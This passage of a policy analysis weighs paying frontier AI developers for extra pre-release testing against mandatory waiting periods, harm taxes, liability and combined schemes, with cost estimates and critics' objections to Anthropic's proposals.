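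The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* pointed out that Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everybody. Competition probably explains much of the difference. By Gan's formula for the value of a lead, if one of three tied developers fell two months behind, its chance of winning would fall from 33.3% to about 30%. If the prize were worth $1 trillion, the expected loss would be about $33 billion. If the law made all three wait, none would fall behind the others, and nobody would have to pay them to wait.

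Like Anthropic's 14 days, the longer wait would slow research without necessarily delaying a release. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are this short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had hoped to gain a year or two. The estimated delays are still much longer than the two or three days that the same group of forecasters expected from Anthropic's six-week training delay, presumably because the wait applies again to each new model.

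### Would rules favour large companies?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and shut out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also complains that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who could switch off a model. Hot Air's opinion piece *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that many of the likely auditors have long-standing personal and financial ties to Anthropic.

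Anthropic's earlier framework, from June 2026, partly answers Le Pogam. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A small start-up would be exempt, but testing would cost a company just over the revenue threshold a much larger share of its revenue than it would cost Anthropic. At the $10 million a week assumed earlier, four weeks of tests would cost 8% of a year's revenue for a developer earning $500 million, and about 0.06% for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate.

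Other critics think the proposal is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI outright. Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts that compulsory tests would constrain developers much. The leading developers already test their models, and a company could write its risk reports only to satisfy the law. A rule can therefore have an additionality problem too, if it only requires what developers were doing anyway. Unlike with a payment, though, the public doesn't pay for those tests.

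President Trump is the main political obstacle to requiring extra testing in America. InfoCom reported that he has warned strict rules could slow the country down and let China catch up. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. A law that delayed American developers by the full 126 days would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead, unless the tighter export controls Amodei also wants slowed China too.

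| | Effect on testing | Cost to the public | What officials must know | Politics in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing payment | Only from developers that accept | Up to $4.9 billion for four weeks from one leading developer | The developer's price, and how long it would have tested unpaid | Large sums need Congress, but a private funder can act alone |
| Compulsory testing with power to block | Reaches unwilling developers too | Inspectors, and benefits that users wait for | How risky the model is and which tests are enough | Opposed by the president |
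| Tax on expected harm | Encourages testing if good results lower the tax | Brings in money | Expected harm, and how optimistic the developer is | Needs a new tax and an agreed measure of harm |
| Liability | Weak where harm exceeds what the developer can pay | Court costs and victims' unpaid losses | Little in advance, but victims need proof afterwards | Already law |

### The case against paying

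The simplest objection to paying is that companies should not need public money to avoid harming other people. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares, and the four-week payment in the earlier example would give it about $2.6 billion, at a cost of about $7.50 per American.

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining costs little, people will take a worthwhile precaution whether the law puts the burden on the person causing the harm or on the victim, though the law still determines who pays. Paying for extra testing implies that a developer is entitled to release a model after whatever testing it likes, so the public has to buy anything more, whereas requiring testing implies that the public has a right not to be exposed to an untested model.

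Developers might also start demanding payment for testing they would otherwise do for free, and payments are hard to withdraw once an industry relies on them. Drug companies still get six months of extra protection for testing medicines on children, although Li and colleagues' figures from 2007 suggest that three months would have been ample for the best-sellers. Payments above cost also make the industry more profitable and can attract new competitors, while a tax makes it less profitable.

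Supporters of payment can reply that paying is less coercive. A developer with good evidence that its model is safe can decline, which limits the damage if officials exaggerate the risk. Officials who can only offer money also can't take a product off the market, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic's models in June. But careless developers can also decline.

Payment can start sooner than a requirement, at least on a small scale. Developers already give American and British evaluators some access for free, and a foundation could fund specific tests within weeks. Payments that need legislation are no faster than a rule, and Congress has still not adopted the safety tax credit proposed in 2025.

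Governments can also pay developers abroad. Britain can't require an American company to hand over a model the company hasn't released there, but it can offer to pay for access. The American government can still interfere, as the White House did in September. The United States seems less likely to pay a Chinese developer while it restricts chip exports to China.

The best reply is that a payment programme could develop the tests that a later law would require. The regulator in Guerreiro and colleagues' model has to know how large a test must be to be sufficient, and nobody knows that for a frontier AI model. Paid trials would show how long particular tests take, how often they raise false alarms and how many skilled people they need. The funder would have to own the results and publish as much as security allowed. Otherwise, the participating developers would know more about the tests than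 the officials writing the law.

### Combining rules and payments

A government could require a minimum testing time and pay for testing beyond it. The minimum would also be the baseline for the payment. The developer in the earlier example would test for six weeks unpaid and for eight weeks if paid $100 million a week.

| Legal minimum | Weeks the law adds | Weeks the funder pays for | Weeks the payment adds | Funder's cost per added week |
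|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8 | 2 | $400 million |
| 4 weeks | 0 | 4 | 2 | $200 million |
| 6 weeks | 0 | 2 | 2 | $100 million |
| 7 weeks | 1 | 1 | 1 | $100 million |

A four-week minimum would add no testing time for this developer but three weeks for a rival that had planned only one. However, every week cut from the minimum would be worth $100 million per model to a developer that receives the payment, so developers would lobby for a low minimum and might treat it as all that careful testing requires.

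Another way to combine paying and requiring is to make every leading developer wait and use public money only for the tests. In the Anthropic example, the company needs $2,556 million for a four-week delay, of which $1,153 million replaces customers lost to rivals. If the rivals also had to wait, much of that $1,153 million loss would disappear. Qi's claim that such a wait makes models worse does not follow from Qi's algebra. The public would pay $40 million for the tests. It could instead pay only for smaller developers' tests, which would weaken the objection that rules favour large companies. Anthropic would still lose up to $1.4 billion in delayed sales, so it would have a strong reason to oppose the law or ask for a shorter wait.

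The industry could also fund the payments, along the lines of Tsoy's suggestion. A 1% levy on Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate would raise about $680 million a year. That would pay for about 17 four-week rounds of tests, but it would cover only about a quarter of the $2,556 million for one four-week delay to an Anthropic release. A levy would remove much of the fairness objection, since taxpayers would not be paying rich companies.

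Governments could offer protection from lawsuits instead of cash. The Treasury would pay nothing, but people harmed by a tested model would lose compensation, and developers would lose one reason to be careful. Amodei rejects this exchange because he thinks obeying a safety law should not excuse a company that was careless.

A government can also pay first and require later. The American scheme for hospital records began with rewards and introduced penalties four years later. An AI programme could pay for new tests for two or three years and then make the ones that worked compulsory. The law would need to set the date at the start, because developers that expected the payments to continue would have little reason to prepare for the rule and a strong reason to lobby against it.
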